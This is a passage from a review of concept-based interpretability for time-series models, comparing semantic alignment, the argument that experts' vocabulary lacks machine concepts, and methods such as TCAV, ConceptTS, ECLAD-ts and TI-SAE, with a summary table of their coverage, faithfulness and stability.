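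De Felice and colleagues argue for semantic alignment, which means building models around experts' concepts from the start. They call a model structurally opaque if people can't follow its calculations, and semantically opaque if people can follow the calculations but don't know what the quantities mean. For example, an engineer can follow a linear formula that updates three hidden values but still can't tell what the values stand for.

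Alignment has two parts. First, each internal variable must equal an expert's concept, given the measurements so far:

P(Z_t = C_t | x≤t) = 1

where Z_t is the model's variable and C_t is the concept. Second, the relations between variables must satisfy constraints that experts accept. An engineer might require, for instance, that wear never decreases as thermal stress rises.

Forecasting makes it harder for a concept to keep its intended meaning. Suppose thermal stress is the running total of degrees above 80, measured each hour. Successive hourly temperatures of 78, 85 and 90 give stress values of 0, 5 and 15. A model that predicts future stress builds each value on the last one, so an early error carries forward. If a variable had a 99% chance of keeping its meaning at each step, it would have a 37% chance of still having it after 100 steps. De Felice and colleagues therefore propose training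 the model on the correct future values of its concepts as well as the current ones.

They argue that post-hoc explanations are not enough, because these are not guaranteed to match the model and users must translate them into their own terms. They also consider the conflict between accuracy and interpretability overstated, but most of the evidence they cite comes from models of static data and text. They concede that an incomplete list of concepts may make a model less accurate. One of their remedies is a side channel, which lets information bypass the concepts.

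To answer the objection that labelling takes too much work, they suggest labelling only some time steps or having a language model propose concepts and supply the labels. Both would reduce the work, but neither guarantees the exact match that their definition requires. ConceptTS used a language model this way and detected some concepts, such as "wind rising", poorly.

### Patterns that people have no word for

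The most serious objection is that the experts' vocabulary may lack the concepts the model uses. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Its examples come from games and language models. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that surprised top players, and the general idea behind it remains unclear. In 2023, Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can learn at least some of the machine concepts they lack.

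Hewitt and colleagues also warn that familiar words encourage confirmation bias. Researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the unit represents what people mean by sentiment, but it may differ systematically. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that its meaning still needs investigation. An ECG cluster named "irregular beat" carries the same risk, since it might also include signals distorted by a loose electrode.

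This objection is convincing when the aim is to check an existing model. ECLAD-ts found that one network relied mainly on an uninterrupted background, a cue that a list of expected events could easily miss. Requiring a new model to use approved concepts would not fully solve the problem, because of concept leakage.

This remedy requires users to learn the new words. Grandmasters are exceptional learners, and they can test a new idea on a chessboard. But a doctor can't learn names for all 1,280 of TI-SAE's concepts, and a hospital record seldom shows whether the doctor has understood one correctly. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a new word is useful only if people can learn it and it is general enough to use often. De Felice and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations can help to discover concepts. The two positions are therefore compatible if people examine and test an extracted pattern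 before building it into a model.

### The routes side by side

In the table, M marks an entry based on an experiment, and A marks one based on a method's design or an argument. Most of the measurements come from one study each, and the studies used different data and tests, so figures in different rows aren't comparable.

| Route | Coverage | Faithfulness | Understandability | Stability | Labour and computing |
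|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples (TCAV) | Only concepts that someone thinks to test (A) | A significant vector can represent its concept poorly (M) | Clear names, if the examples fit them (A) | Two of nine results held in all five heart networks (M) | Experts label, select or simulate examples (A) |
| Formulas and rules (C-SHAP, TSXplain) | No separate score for a pattern without a formula (A) | Removing TSXplain's points changed 73% of predictions (M); C-SHAP can create unrealistic signals (A) | Most answers from 13 people approved of TSXplain's texts (M) | Fixed formulas, but results depend on settings chosen by hand (A) | No labels; about 6,400 network runs for one C-SHAP explanation (A) |
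| Readable bottlenecks (ConceptTS) | Error of 15.4 from concepts alone, 12.7 with unnamed numbers (M) | Forecasts depend on the concepts, but correcting them raised the error by 52% (M) | Readable definitions, but up to 1,240 values per forecast (A) | Fixed definitions, but retraining may change the computed values (A) | A language model replaces labelling, but the forecaster needs training (A) |
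| Clusters of activations (ECLAD-ts) | Can reveal cues that nobody listed (M) | Located planted patterns better than competing methods (M) | Someone must interpret the marked stretches (A) | Sensitive to the number of clusters (M) | No labels, but people must inspect the clusters (A) |
| Segments and prototypes (ConceptTime, Obermair and colleagues) | ConceptTime's accuracy ranged from 8 points below the best black box to level with it (M) | Deleting ConceptTime's top-ranked segments did slightly more damage than random deletion (M) | People labelled 67% to 79% of signals correctly from prototypes (M) | Retraining ConceptTime's forecaster can change what a concept means (A) | No concept labels; an extra model to train (A) |
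| Sparse autoencoders (TI-SAE, CADENCE) | Best CADENCE entries matched diagnoses with an average AUC of 0.88 (M) | TI-SAE led on four of five networks in one deletion test and one of five in another (M) | Clinicians rated TI-SAE's names 4.1 to 4.4 out of 5 (M) | Main variables mostly survived retraining, but activity correlated at only 0.41 (M) | No concept labels; a large dictionary to train and name (A) |
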